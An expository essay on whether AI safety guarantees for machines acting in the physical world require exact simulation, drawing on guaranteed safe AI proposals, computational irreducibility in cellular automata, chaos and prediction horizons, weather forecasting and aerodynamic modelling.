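# Predicting the Physical World Well Enough to Act: Approximate Models, Full Simulation, and How Much of the World a Task Involves

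## The argument and the terms it uses

Engineers, pilots and planners predict what the physical world will do before they act in it, using models that leave most of the world out. People in AI safety, the field that tries to keep AI systems from doing harm, disagree about how far this practice can go. Some researchers want an AI system to come with a mathematical guarantee about what it will do once it runs a laboratory, a factory or an aircraft. Sceptics answer that nobody can give such a guarantee. One of their reasons is that, to know exactly what will happen, a computer would have to work out the physics before it happens. This argument has the following steps.

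1. Anyone who guarantees that an action is safe has to predict the action's effects.
2. The effects of a machine's action are physical events.
3. Predicting physical events exactly means computing the physics, and finishing before the events themselves.
4. No computer can do that for anything as large as the surroundings of a working machine.
5. So nobody can guarantee that a machine's action is safe.

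The problem comes from the word "exactly". Premise 1 is about prediction and premise 3 is about exact prediction, so the conclusion follows only if a guarantee requires exact prediction, which it often doesn't. To promise that a shelf will hold forty books, a carpenter needs an upper limit on the weight of the books and a lower limit on the strength of the wood, but doesn't need to know the path of each molecule in the shelf.

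Engineers work this way every day, and that is the usual reply to the argument. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro (2024), in *Request for areas of confusion about AI safety and formal physics*, complained of widespread misunderstanding about how physics and test data combine to give engineering models. As Omohundro describes the method, engineers take their equations and material properties partly from fundamental physics and partly from experiments, compute with them, and bound the probability that the system fails. The more physics they know, the fewer experiments they need. According to Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and the failure rate has since dropped below 0.4% per decade. They credit the drop to a deeper theory of civil engineering. Better steel and regular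 inspection surely helped too, but none of the improvement came from simulating molecules.

People who make the counter-reply accept all this about bridges and wings, but they argue that flying an aircraft is one small part of operating it. Somebody also has to get it a place in crowded airspace, find a spare pump when a supplier goes bankrupt, and trust that the night-shift mechanic tightened the right bolts. The equations for the wing don't cover any of these tasks. A commenter in *What are the known difficulties with this alignment approach* argues more generally that people can build AI safely if they restrict it in time and space and keep it to problems narrow enough to oversee, but that they have a "tremendous incentive" to use it on long, sprawling and complicated ones.

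The two sides are mostly answering different questions. Premise 4 is about speed, or whether the computation can finish before the event. Some processes may be computationally irreducible, meaning that nobody can find the outcome in fewer steps than the process itself takes. The engineers' reply is about accuracy, or how close the answer has to be to the truth. The counter-reply is about breadth, or how much of the world the answer has to cover. Breadth is an unstated issue in premise 2 of the numbered argument, since nobody has said which effects "the effects" includes.

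A model can do well on one of these and badly on the others. The rule of thumb "this airline cancels one flight in fifty" takes no computing and covers every cause from fog to a missing co-pilot, but a passenger can't use it to predict whether tomorrow's flight will leave. Accident investigators can reconstruct the last minutes of a flight in fine detail, but doing so takes months.

### The terms, on one scheduled flight

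A *model* is a set of rules that calculates some quantities from others. For example, if an aircraft flies a 900-kilometre route at an airspeed of 800 kilometres an hour against a headwind of 50, its ground speed is 750, and the model "distance divided by ground speed" gives a flight time of 72 minutes. A pilot can work this out in moments with a pencil. A *simulation* is a model that a computer runs forward in time. For the same flight, it starts from the aircraft's position, speed and fuel, calculates how they change over the next second, updates them, and repeats this some 4,300 times until landing. *Full simulation* is the extreme case, in which the computer calculates every step at the finest level of detail known to matter. The argument in premises is about full simulation.

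Whether a model is good enough depends on the *quantity of interest*, the number or event that somebody has to predict. On a flight, this may be the arrival time for a passenger with a connection, the fuel left on landing for the captain, or the highest stress in the wing for a structural engineer. None of them needs to know where each parcel of air ended up. A five-minute error in the arrival time is harmless to most people, but the same percentage error in the stress might not be.

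Every model also has a *domain of validity*, the range of conditions in which somebody has shown it to be accurate enough. The 72-minute sum works for steady cruise in a steady wind. It fails when controllers make the aircraft circle before landing, and it would be inaccurate for a very short flight, where climb and descent take up most of the trip. A domain of validity can depend on people as well as on weather. If a driverless car covers a million miles without its test driver stepping in, Dalrymple and colleagues accept that its failure rate is probably below one in a million miles under the same conditions. But human drivers may get used to such cars and start to drive more aggressively around them, which would change the conditions.

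A *world model* is a description of how a system's surroundings respond to its actions, used to predict what would happen if the system took a given action. The flight-time calculation becomes part of a world model when an autopilot uses it to compare two cruising speeds. Current writing on AI also uses the term more loosely. Stanford HAI's *Why Governing World Models Is AI's Next Big Policy Challenge* distinguishes renderers, which produce convincing images, from simulators, which capture the underlying physics, and planners, which choose an action. A renderer can produce a convincing image of a hospital wing that would not stand up, so a guarantee cannot rest on how realistic the image looks.

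A *task model* is a world model that holds only the variables on which success or safety at one task depends. A task model for keeping the aircraft at 10,000 metres needs only a fairly short list: speed, weight, air density, engine thrust and the angles of the control surfaces. Running the route for a year is an *open task*, one whose outcome depends on people, events or systems that nobody can list in full beforehand, such as a strike at the fuel depot, a volcanic eruption, the recall of an engine part or a sick passenger over the sea. People disagree about how much of this a partial model can safely leave out.

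People partly draw the line between closed and open themselves, by installing sensors and setting rules. Strange Loop Canon's *The future of work is world models* observes that world models already exist for factories, power grids, airspace and warehouses, which are expensive, full of instruments and subject to tight operating rules.

### Guaranteed safe AI

The dispute matters most to a family of proposals that Dalrymple and colleagues call guaranteed safe AI. Each design has a world model, a safety specification that states mathematically which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that checks whether the AI system meets the specification according to the world model.

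A bath tap that mixes hot and cold water automatically shows how the world model, the safety specification and the verifier fit together. The world model includes a rule for the temperature of the mix. If a share *h* of the water comes from the hot pipe at temperature *H*, and the rest from the cold pipe at temperature *C*, the water leaves the tap at *hH* + (1 − *h*)*C*. The world model also assumes that the hot supply never exceeds 65 °C and the cold supply never exceeds 20 °C. The safety specification is that water never leaves the tap above 45 °C. Suppose the tap's controller never lets *h* rise above 0.55. The verifier, which could be a person working by hand, calculates the worst case as 0.55 × 65 + 0.45 × 20 = 44.75 °C. The controller therefore meets the specification for every bath run under those assumptions, which no number of thermometer readings could establish.

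Then a plumber sets the boiler to 80 °C. The same tap can now deliver water at 53 °C, even though the proof still contains no mistake. Only the world model is wrong, which is why so much of the argument over guaranteed safe AI is about prediction.

Each part is harder to build for real systems. A specification such as "cause no harm to any human" needs formal definitions of harm and causation, and researchers have so far offered only theoretical proposals for both. The definition allows the verifier to produce a full proof, a bound on the probability of a violation, or an estimate of such a bound that converges on the right value with more computation. The world model should cover all potential future effects relevant to the specification. Where feasible, it should be a sound over-approximation, meaning that it allows every outcome that can happen and possibly some that cannot.

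That condition demands breadth and caution, but not exact prediction. Dalrymple and colleagues say that the world model need not be "complete", and that the right level of detail depends on the specification and on where the AI will work. They rank the options by how much safety each would give if it worked, from Level 0, with no world model, to Level 5, where the specification has to hold in every possible world and so no model is necessary. A learned simulator that nobody can inspect is at Level 1, and causal models that human experts have fully audited are at Level 3. Fundamental physics comes in only at Level 4, with models formally verified as faithful simplifications of physical law. At that level the proposal does run into something like premise 4, because Dalrymple and colleagues name "immense computational complexity" as a main challenge. One system may mix levels. The airline's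 system, for example, could have strong models of its own sensors, such as fuel gauges, and weaker ones of the people around it, such as passengers.

They respond to the objection that the world is too complex to model partly by arguing that a world model can include its own uncertainty, which then affects the strength of the guarantee. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each of *n* steps, an AI policy proved safe in the model will be safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. If we divide the 72-minute flight into one-minute steps and let ε be one in a million, the bound is about 0.99993, which leaves up to 7 flights in 100,000 on which the proof offers no protection. An airline with a thousand such flights a day could have one every two weeks. Most of those would presumably land safely, since an error in the model doesn't always cause a crash, but the calculation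 shows how quickly small errors add up over a long task. Someone also has to estimate ε, which can be measured from past records for wind forecasts but is close to a guess for a strike at the fuel depot.

The mathematician Jobst Heitzig, answering Omohundro's request, raised the same worry in a more basic form. Proofs only ever apply to a formal model, and all models are wrong to some extent, so it is unclear what the guarantee covers. Heitzig also doubted that probabilities suit human behaviour or unique large events, and leaned towards planning for the worst case. Dalrymple and colleagues answer part of this by arguing that every strategy for safe AI rests on some beliefs about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit. That seems right, and it is a good reason to prefer written assumptions to hidden ones, but writing assumptions down doesn't make them true.

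Critics ask how many tasks the approach could cover. In a comment on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, which defends the approach, one critic asked for an estimate of "what fraction of economically valuable work" would remain if people confined powerful AI to tasks they can formally verify. The critic also asked how anyone would produce a sound over-approximation of human psychology.

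The *Safeguarded AI programme thesis v2*, from the British government's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), lists balancing energy grids, managing supply chains and designing clinical trials among the programme's possible uses. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page describes a turn in the programme's current work towards a toolkit for mathematical assurance and towards cybersecurity. The agency attributes this turn to the rapid advance of AI, so it shouldn't be taken as evidence that the physical world was too hard. Proofs are still easier to apply to software. *Open questions in physical AI safety* explains that developers can test a digital action on a perfect copy of its surroundings, because those surroundings are themselves data, while every physical counterpart of such a test is "an estimate, not a guarantee".

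### Simulation in place of experiment

The argument about outrunning physics also comes up in debates about how powerful AI could become. Some people expect that a very capable AI could design medicines, materials or weapons almost entirely by computation. They reason that the basic laws of everyday physics are known, so an experiment is mostly a way to save computing time. Experiments take weeks, cost money and can be noticed by other people, and an AI that could do without them would move much faster than one that had to wait for a laboratory.

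Sceptics appeal to both speed and accuracy. A passage in *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* attributes the limit on prediction to the exponentially growing computation that exact simulation requires, and to the errors that accumulate when the simulation is simplified to reduce it. Understanding AI's *Why I'm skeptical simulation can enable superintelligence* adds that an accurate simulation itself takes a lot of real-world data, which would be true even if computers were infinitely fast. As Dalrymple and colleagues concede in a footnote, a perfect model of physical dynamics could not by itself show whether a molecule is toxic to humans, because the answer depends on facts about human cells that nobody can deduce from physics alone and that have to be measured.

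So people use the same premise in one debate to doubt that anyone can prove an AI safe, and in the other to doubt that the AI could be so dangerous. Dalrymple and colleagues argue that the most worrying scenarios assume an AI that carries out complicated plans with high reliability, and that if the world is predictable enough for that, it must be possible to build world models accurate enough for safety.

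The inference is weaker than it looks, because a machine carrying out a plan can watch what happens, correct itself and try again, and it needs only one plan that works. For example, a laboratory robot can test ten thousand compounds and keep the one that works, without a model that could have picked it out beforehand, but a guarantee about the robot has to cover all ten thousand.

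## Whether a computer can outrun the process it predicts

A computer can easily outrun some processes. A laptop can calculate the date of an eclipse a century ahead in a fraction of a second, because it can compute the orbits in large time steps. The argument that nobody can guarantee a machine's behaviour assumes that the physical world is full of processes that don't allow such large steps.

In *Undecidability and Intractability in Theoretical Physics*, the physicist Stephen Wolfram (1985) argued that a computer cannot always outrun the process it predicts. To predict a system in fewer steps than the system takes, a predictor has to compute in a more sophisticated way than the system does. But the predictor is also a physical system, and some physical systems can carry out any computation that a computer can. No predictor can be more sophisticated than those systems, so none has a general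 method for predicting them in fewer steps. Anyone who wants the outcome has to run the process or a simulation of it. Wolfram called such processes computationally irreducible and suggested that they may be the normal case in physics.

### Rule 30 and rule 102

Wolfram's standard examples are cellular automata. An elementary cellular automaton is a row of cells, each black or white, that all update at the same time at each step. A cell's next colour depends only on its own colour and those of its two neighbours. Three cells have eight possible colourings, and a rule sets the next colour for each, so there are 2⁸ = 256 rules, which Wolfram numbered from 0 to 255.

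To apply rule 30 to a cell, ask whether its left neighbour is black, and then whether the cell itself or its right neighbour is black. If exactly one answer is yes, the cell turns black. Otherwise it turns white. With 1 for black and 0 for white, a single black cell grows like this over four steps:

```
step 0        1
step 1       111
step 2      11001
step 3     1101111
step 4    110010001
```

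At step 2 of Rule 30, the middle cell is white because it and its left neighbour were both black at step 1. Writing 1 for black and 0 for white, the middle column begins 1, 1, 0, 1, 1. *Announcing the Rule 30 Prizes* (Wolfram, 2019) reports that the column doesn't settle into a repeating pattern in its first billion steps. To find the millionth entry by running the rule, a computer has to update about a trillion cells.

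Rule 102 looks similar, but a computer can predict its result without simulating every step. A cell turns black if exactly one of two cells, itself and its right neighbour, is black. After two steps, its right neighbour has been counted twice and cancels out, so the result depends only on the starting colours of the cell itself and the one two places to its right. The same cancellation happens after four steps, eight steps, and so on. A computer can therefore find a cell's colour after 1,024 steps by comparing its starting colour with that of the cell 1,024 places to its right, whereas step-by-step simulation would take 524,800 updates. *From Grind to Grasp*, a 2026 paper on saving computation, gives the general formula.

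Nobody has found a way to compute the cells of rule 30 directly. In *A New Kind of Science* (2002), Wolfram recalls spending a huge amount of time looking for one, and says that his failure first led him to the idea of irreducibility.

Irreducibility limits the number of steps, though, and premise 4 is about time. If an irreducible automaton built from falling dominoes took a minute per row, a laptop could compute the same rows millions of times faster. So the claim about outrunning physics also requires physical steps to happen at least as fast as the computer's. They do at the scale of molecules, because each molecule in the air of a room collides billions of times a second, all of them at once, and a computer needs many atoms to store the position of one molecule.

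### What mathematicians have proved

Rule 110 is the best-understood hard case among the 256. The mathematician Matthew Cook proved that it is universal, meaning that with the right starting row it can carry out any computation. Wolfram argues that no machine can always outrun a universal system, because the system can emulate that machine, which would then have to outrun itself. The argument needs some care because emulation takes extra steps, but computer scientists proved a related result, the time hierarchy theorem, in the 1960s. It establishes that there are questions a program can answer in a given time that no program can answer in substantially less.

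Extra processors may not help either. According to *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* (2025), predicting many cellular automata is a P-complete problem. Computer scientists expect such problems to be hard to split among processors working in parallel, but this expectation rests on an unproved conjecture.

The claim that irreducibility extends from automata to natural systems is also a conjecture. Wolfram's 1985 paper lists physical systems in which people can construct universal computers, including electric circuits, networks of chemical reactions and gases of hard spheres, though he called the constructions "arcane". He proposed that irreducible behaviour is common even without them. *Prediction*, a 2010 paper on forecasting complex systems, treats the irreducibility of most dynamical systems as proven, but "most" there refers to systems chosen at random from all possible ones, and real systems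 such as bridges and rivers are not a random sample of these.

Even for rule 30, it is not known whether a computer can outrun the process. One of Wolfram's prize questions is whether finding the *n*th cell of the middle column takes at least order *n* computational effort. Running the rule takes order *n*² updates, and *Diagonal Bases and Diagonal Periods of Elementary Cellular Automata* (2026) notes that any improvement on *n*² would be of interest. Another prize question is whether the column ever becomes periodic. *Finite Configurations Cannot Generate a Constant Trace in Rule 30* (2026) rules out a column that stays one colour for ever, but does not rule out any longer repeating pattern.

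A process can also take many steps to reach a trivial result. In *P vs. NP and the Difficulty of Computation*, Wolfram ran all 4,096 of the simplest two-state Turing machines, which are idealised computers that read and write symbols on a tape. Machine 378 takes up to 4,093 steps on a ten-digit binary number and leaves the number unchanged. By checking every machine, Wolfram could also prove that no machine of that size can compute certain functions quickly, although a larger one might.

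Two results from the autumn of 2026 show why it is risky to assume either that a computational shortcut exists or that it doesn't. Since 1999 many computer scientists had relied on the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which implies that no method for solving a standard logic puzzle called 3-SAT is much better than exhaustive search. Voss (2026) reports in *AI Models Independently Refute 27-Year-Old ETH Conjecture* that AI models from OpenAI and Anthropic refuted the hypothesis in October. However, Anthropic's shortcut beats exhaustive search only on puzzles with more than 10¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ variables, far more than there are atoms in the observable universe. A month later both companies released proofs that a different shortcut does not exist. Aaronson (2026) explains in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* that computing the permanent of a table of numbers, which is closely related to the determinant,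 takes more than polynomially many additions and multiplications. It is therefore possible to prove that there is no shortcut, but such proofs concern particular calculations, and nobody has one for predicting the weather.

### A predictor inside the world it predicts

The physicist David Wolpert proved a separate limit in 2001. No physical computer can reliably predict the future state of every system from its description before that state arrives. The proof doesn't depend on chaos or on infinite systems, and it would apply even to an infinitely fast computer.

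A computer can be unable to make a correct forecast when the forecast affects what it predicts. If a computer must announce at 11:59 whether a lamp will be on at noon, and an electrician has wired the lamp to do the opposite, the announcement will be wrong however accurate the computer's model of physics is. An outside observer whose prediction doesn't affect the lamp can still predict it perfectly.

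A theorem like this rules out a predictor that is right about everything, but a predictor could still be right about bridges, whose behavior doesn't depend on the forecast. Even a forecast that influences its subject can come true. If drivers who hear of a delay of *p* minutes change their routes so that the real delay becomes 30 − *p*/2 minutes, then a forecast of 20 minutes will be correct. There is no such forecast for the lamp, because it has only two states and always takes the one that wasn't forecast.

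### Asking a coarser question

Engineers rarely want the colour of every cell in a cellular automaton. In *Computational Irreducibility and the Predictability of Complex Physical Systems* (2004), the physicists Israeli and Goldenfeld tested whether automata become easier to predict after coarse-graining, which replaces many small-scale variables with a few larger-scale ones that follow their own rules. They gave the details in a longer 2006 paper, *Coarse-graining of cellular automata, emergence, and the predictability of complex systems*.

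They divided the row into blocks of *N* cells and calculated what happens to a block over *N* steps, for every possible colouring of the block and its two neighbours. Then they chose a projection, a table that replaces each block with a single coarse cell and so discards information. The projection works only if starting blocks that become the same coarse cells always produce results that become the same coarse cell. The coarse cells then follow an automaton of their own, and projecting the first row and running the coarse rule gives exactly the same picture as running the full rule and projecting at the end. If the projection fails, one tries another projection or block size. For blocks of four cells, they tried all 65,534 ways to project onto black and white.

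Rule 146 is a good example to work by hand, because its behaviour looks random. A cell turns black only if the three cells above it (one directly above and one to either side) are 001, 100 or 111, where 1 means black. We can group the cells into blocks of three and treat each block as one coarse cell, which is black only if all three of its cells are black.

Three adjacent black cells can come only from five adjacent black cells in the row above. The three cells depend on five cells in that row, and each of the three overlapping triples in those five has to be 001, 100 or 111, where 1 is black. If the first triple is 001, the next begins with 01, which no permitted triple does. If the first is 100, the next has to be 001, and the one after that fails for the same reason. So the first triple is 111, and only 111 can follow it, which makes all five cells black. By the same reasoning, five adjacent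 black cells come only from seven, and seven only from nine.

A block is therefore solid black after three steps only if it and both neighbouring blocks were solid black at the start. This is rule 128, a simple rule in which black regions shrink steadily from both ends, so an unbroken run of *L* black cells has length *L* − 2*t* after *t* steps, until it disappears. A run of 30 shrinks to 10 after ten steps whatever surrounds it, and predicting this doesn't require working out the complicated pattern of single cells on either side.

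Israeli and Goldenfeld found a coarse-graining for 240 of the 256 rules. They failed with rules 30, 45, 106 and 154 and their mirror images and colour-swaps, and suspected they had simply run out of computing power. One of their successes is rule 184, a crude model of a single-lane road on which a car moves forward if the space ahead is free. Grouping its cells in pairs gives an automaton with three colours, which represent empty road, flowing traffic and jams.

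Rule 110, which is universal, is also among the 240. People usually cite this result, but it is weaker than it sounds. Under rule 110, the sequence 01010 appears only if it is put in the starting row. If we call a block black when it is 01010 and white otherwise, the coarse picture goes white after one step and stays white. This correctly predicts an irreducible process, but we learn almost nothing from it. The other coarse-grainings of rule 110 keep most of the detail and reduce the work only by a constant factor. A universal automaton with 14 colours is a better example. Its coarse version tracks three kinds of lasting structure, although Israeli and Goldenfeld had to fill in some blank entries in the automaton's rule to get it.

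They have therefore proved that an irreducible process can have predictable features, but not how often those include the features people care about. *Complexity is Elusive*, in Physical Review Focus, reported that Wolfram found this "nice, small paper" useful but not very surprising. He thought the interesting question was when large-scale rules emerge. That seems fair, and his own writing allows for the result. The 1985 paper ends by acknowledging that people may still find questions with simpler answers, and in *Can AI Solve Science?* Wolfram attributes the success of science to "pockets of computational reducibility" inside irreducible systems.

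The philosopher Hamed Tabatabaei Ghomi (2022), in *Setting the Demons Loose*, examined the possible meanings of irreducibility and found that none rules out prediction in the ordinary sense. If it means that no single method can tell, for every starting row, whether the process will ever stop, there can still be many methods that each work for a large class of rows. If it means that no method's running time grows more slowly as the number of steps increases, that determines which method is faster only in the long run, and a method with a worse growth rate can finish first over a short run. If it means that prediction is what computer scientists call NP-hard, like finding the shortest route through many towns, only the exact answer is out of reach, and a good approximate route may be easy to find.

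Tabatabaei Ghomi concludes that irreducibility guarantees unpredictability only when predictions must cover all cases at once, over infinite time or with infinite precision. No science meets those standards. Forecasters instead measure how accurate their predictions are, using scores such as the Brier score, which is 0 for perfect forecasts and 2 for fully confident forecasts that are always wrong. A forecaster who correctly predicts rain on six of ten rainy days scores 0.48 if she states 60% confidence in her prediction each day and 0.66 if she states 90%.

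The argument shows that an irreducible process isn't necessarily unpredictable. Determining whether a particular process is predictable requires looking at how errors grow.

### Chaos and the prediction horizon

Chaos limits prediction in a different way. According to Wolfram, predicting a chaotic system requires complete information about its starting state, while predicting an irreducible one requires a great deal of work even with that information. A process can be chaotic without being irreducible. One example starts with a number between 0 and 1 and repeatedly doubles it, dropping any whole part each time. Every error doubles at each step, but the result after *t* steps can be found directly by multiplying the starting number by 2ᵗ and dropping the whole part.

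In a chaotic system a small error δ grows roughly as δe^(λ*t*), where λ, the Lyapunov exponent, measures how fast nearby states separate. A forecast stops being useful when the error reaches the largest amount that the user can tolerate, Δ. Setting the two equal and solving for time gives the prediction horizon:

T ≈ (1/λ) ln(Δ/δ)

Progress is slow because T grows only with the logarithm of measurement accuracy. Measuring the starting state ten times more accurately adds (ln 10)/λ, or about 2.3/λ, to T, and the next tenfold improvement adds only the same amount again.

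Suppose errors in a wind forecast double every day and a half, so that λ is about 0.46 per day. A forecaster who knows the wind to within 0.1 metres a second, and can tolerate an error of 10 metres a second, has a horizon of ten days. Instruments ten times more accurate would extend it to fifteen days, and instruments a hundred times more accurate to twenty.

λ varies enormously between systems. The orbits of the inner planets are chaotic too, but 1/λ is about five million years, which is too long to matter when planning a space mission. At the other extreme, *Prediction* points out that each of the roughly 10²⁵ molecules in an office becomes unpredictable after a few collisions. Each collision multiplies an error in a molecule's path by about a hundred, so a tenfold better measurement extends the prediction by less than a tenth of a nanosecond. Yet a cheap thermometer on the wall gives a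 steady reading, because temperature is an average over all the molecules.

### Simulated time and computing time

Molecular dynamics is the closest thing to full simulation that scientists use routinely. The program calculates the force on every atom, moves the atoms forward by about two femtoseconds (two millionths of a billionth of a second), and repeats. For a small protein in water, about 25,000 atoms, a good graphics processor simulates roughly a microsecond per day. At that rate, simulating one second would take about 2,700 years. Anton 3, a supercomputer D. E. Shaw Research designed specifically for molecular dynamics, is around two hundred times faster but still hundreds of millions of times slower than the real process. Even these simulations use simplified forces, because computing them from quantum chemistry takes far longer. Simulations that resolve every eddy in the air around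 an aircraft also run much slower than the flight itself.

The weather is a vastly larger system, but forecasters' computers easily outrun it. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) divides the atmosphere into boxes about nine kilometres wide. Each holds more than 10³⁴ molecules, which the model replaces with a handful of numbers such as temperature, humidity and wind. Because these change slowly, one step can cover several minutes. This is coarse-graining, but unlike the rules in the rule 146 example, the rules for the boxes aren't exact. A thundercloud can be smaller than a box, so the model has to estimate its effects.

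Machine-learned models are faster still. They learn from decades of past weather to predict the state of the atmosphere some hours ahead, then repeat that step to forecast further. ECMWF began running one alongside its physics-based model in February 2025 and reported that it was up to 20% more accurate on some measures and used about a thousandth of the energy. The American weather agency NOAA introduced AIGFS in December 2025, which uses 0.3% of the computing of its physics-based counterpart. Google DeepMind's WeatherNext 2, from November 2025, takes less than a minute on a single chip to produce a forecast.

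| What the computer simulates | Simulated time | Computing time | Speed compared with nature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small protein in water, one graphics processor | 1 microsecond | 1 day | about 86 billion times slower |
| Small protein in water, Anton 3 | about 200 microseconds | 1 day | about 430 million times slower |
| Global weather, physics-based | 10 days | about 1 hour | 240 times faster |
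| Global weather, AIGFS | 16 days | about 40 minutes | nearly 600 times faster |
| Global weather, WeatherNext 2 | 15 days | under 1 minute | over 20,000 times faster |

The learned models have weaknesses. NOAA found that AIGFS predicted the tracks of tropical storms better than the older model at long range, but predicted their intensity less accurately. Zhongwei Zhang and colleagues reported in 2025 that ECMWF's physics-based model still beat the leading learned ones on record-breaking heat, cold and wind, for which the training data contain few or no examples. Most learned models also start from a physics-based system's estimate of the current weather.

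A speed advantage of 20,000 doesn't make the forecast horizon 20,000 times longer. Meteorologists have put the limit for day-to-day weather at about two weeks since the 1960s, when Edward Lorenz argued that errors in small eddies grow faster than errors in large weather systems. If he was right, the formula overestimates T, because each further improvement in measurement adds less time than the last. Fuqing Zhang and colleagues estimated in 2019 that cutting today's starting errors tenfold would extend the limit by up to five days in the middle latitudes, and by much less for thunderstorms.

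Trent Vonich and Gregory Hakim challenged the two-week limit in 2025. They took GraphCast, an earlier Google DeepMind model, and adjusted its starting states until its forecasts for 2020 matched what had happened. Errors at ten days fell by 86%, and the forecasts kept some skill for more than thirty days. Forecasters can't use this method, because finding those starting states requires the later weather. The experiment also doesn't establish that the two-week limit is too low, though it may be. When Vonich and Hakim gave the same states to a different learned model, the improvement was at most 21%, so part of the gain probably came from cancelling GraphCast's own faults. Tobias Selz and George Craig had also found in 2023 that a similar model doesn't reproduce the rapid early growth of very small errors, and a model without that growth will make the atmosphere look more predictable than it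 is.

Forecasters deal with the limit partly by predicting probabilities and averages instead of definite events. They run the model dozens of times from slightly different starting states and count how many runs produce, say, a storm over Hamburg. If 15 runs out of 50 do, they forecast a 30% chance. Further ahead, they stop predicting individual storms and predict averages, such as whether the coming season will be wetter than usual.

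### Which versions of the claim survive

A computer can't outrun the process it predicts if it has to predict the exact state of anything that contains moving molecules. Information about the starting state stops being enough to predict the exact state in less than a nanosecond, and the computation would be infeasible even if it didn't. But a guarantee doesn't require the exact state, since people can guarantee that a shelf will hold without knowing where each of its molecules is.

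A computer can usually predict statistics without simulating every detail of the process. Gas pressure, average rainfall and the share of simulation runs with a storm don't depend on where each molecule went. There are exceptions in theory. Wolfram's 1985 paper points out that it can be undecidable whether a mathematical model of a magnet changes abruptly from one phase to another, but only if the magnet is infinitely large. In practice, a statistic may not be what the user needs. An airline can plan a winter around the average number of storms, but a pilot wants to know about the particular storm over the runway.

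Some single quantities can be predicted without simulating the whole process, but a small question doesn't always have a shortcut. The colour of one cell in rule 30 is a single bit, yet as far as anyone knows it takes an enormous amount of work to find, while the length of a black run in rule 146 takes one subtraction. A quantity is easier to predict when it depends less on details that nobody can measure or compute. In a pinball machine, the slot the ball ends up in depends on such details, but whether it reaches the bottom within a few minutes hardly does. Conservation of energy limits the ball's speed whatever path it takes, so that limit can be found without any simulation.

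Designers can also make the things they build easier or harder to predict. A lottery company designs its drum so that tiny differences in the balls' starting positions decide the winning numbers. Engineers mostly do the opposite, adding stiffness, friction and damping so that small differences die away before they affect anything that matters.

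## How engineers predict flight and structures with approximate models

An airliner has to land slowly, because runways are short, but below a certain speed, the stall speed, its wing can no longer hold it up. The air around a wing near stall is turbulent and chaotic, and nobody can predict where each eddy will go. Yet anyone can work out the stall speed with a pencil, using the lift equation:

L = ½ρV²SC_L

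L is the lift, ρ the density of the air, V the airspeed and S the wing area. C_L, the lift coefficient, is a number that depends mostly on the wing's shape and on its angle to the oncoming air. In steady level flight the lift equals the weight W. Putting in the highest C_L that the wing can reach and solving for speed gives the stall speed:

V = √(2W / (ρSC_L))

An airliner about the size of an Airbus A320, with a landing mass of 64.5 tonnes, weighs about 633,000 newtons. Its wing area is 122.6 m², and air at sea level has a density of 1.225 kg/m³. With its slats and flaps out (the movable panels along the front and back of the wing), its lift coefficient, C_L, reaches about 2.8. The stall speed is then 55 metres a second, or just under 200 km/h.

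Because stall speed depends on the square root of C_L, a small percentage error in C_L changes the speed by about half that percentage. If the true C_L is 5% lower, the stall speed is 1.4 metres a second higher. Regulators require a landing approach speed at least 23% above the stall speed, or 67 metres a second here. That margin is about nine times the 1.4 metre a second error.

The lift coefficient, C_L, accounts for all the difficult physics in the lift equation, but the equation can't be used to calculate it. Aerodynamicists have a series of models that can calculate it, at least in some conditions. Each model in the series includes more of what the air does and takes more computing than the one before.

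### Models without friction

Lifting-line theory, which Ludwig Prandtl published in 1918, treats the wing as a single line of swirling air. Air leaks around the wingtips from the high pressure below to the low pressure above, and the swirls that trail behind push down the air that the wing is flying through. The wing therefore meets the air at a smaller angle and produces less lift. If the lift is spread along the span in the most efficient way, the theory gives

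C_L = 2πα / (1 + 2/A)

where α is the wing's angle in radians, measured from the angle at which it produces no lift, and A is the span squared divided by the wing area. For the example airliner A is about 9.5. At five degrees an infinitely long wing would have a C_L of 0.55, and this one has 0.45.

Lifting-line theory leaves out the actual shape of the wing. Panel methods, which engineers developed in the 1960s, account for it by covering the whole surface with small panels. Each panel has an unknown strength, and the method chooses the strengths so that no air flows through any panel. With 5,000 panels, a laptop can solve the resulting 5,000 simultaneous equations in seconds.

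Both methods ignore friction between the air and the wing, so the calculated air always follows the surface and the calculated wing never stalls. At 30 degrees the formula above gives a C_L of 2.7, although a real wing without flaps would have stalled at about half that angle. A panel method therefore works well for estimating how lift is spread along a wing in cruise, but it cannot find the stall speed on its own. Other sciences choose models in the same way. American Scientist's *Approximating Reality* (2023) gives the example of astrophysicists, who can treat a star as a perfect sphere when they study its evolution over billions of years, but not when they study how sound waves cross it.

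### Turbulence, averaged or computed

Friction matters most in the boundary layer, the thin layer of air next to the wing's surface. Air touching the surface doesn't move relative to it, and the air just above moves slowly. When the wing tilts too far, this slow air can no longer keep moving towards the rear, where the pressure is higher, and the flow separates from the surface. The wing stalls when enough of the flow separates.

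To calculate separation, engineers use the Navier–Stokes equations, which are Newton's laws of motion applied to a fluid. The equations already coarse-grain the air by treating it as continuous. That works very well for the air over a wing but not for everything on the aircraft. Ingenia's *Engineering simulation across scales* gives the example of burning kerosene, which sets off more than 5,000 chemical reactions at any instant. Engineers need a different model to follow those reactions.

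Engineers can handle turbulence with the least computation by averaging the equations of airflow over time, which gives the Reynolds-averaged Navier–Stokes equations, or RANS. But the equations contain products of velocities, and the averages of these products can't be calculated from the average velocities alone. For example, if the air at some point moves up at 2 metres a second half the time and down at 2 metres a second the other half, its average vertical velocity is zero, but the average of the squared velocity is 4. Averaging therefore leaves more unknowns than equations. Engineers estimate the extra unknowns with a turbulence model, a formula whose constants they have fitted to experiments.

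Philippe Spalart of Boeing, who co-wrote one of the most widely used turbulence models, wrote in *Strategies for turbulence modelling and simulations* (2000) that the simpler models are "trained in such a small pool of simple shear flows" that there is no deep reason for them to work on complex ones. He also gave Julian Hunt's explanation of why they often work anyway. When air bends quickly around an obstacle, the turbulence has no time to affect the average flow, so a wrong turbulence model causes little error. In a smooth boundary layer the turbulence does have time, but the models were fitted to that kind of flow. Neither reason applies to a stalled wing, because the turbulence changes as fast as the flow around it and the models weren't fitted to anything similar.

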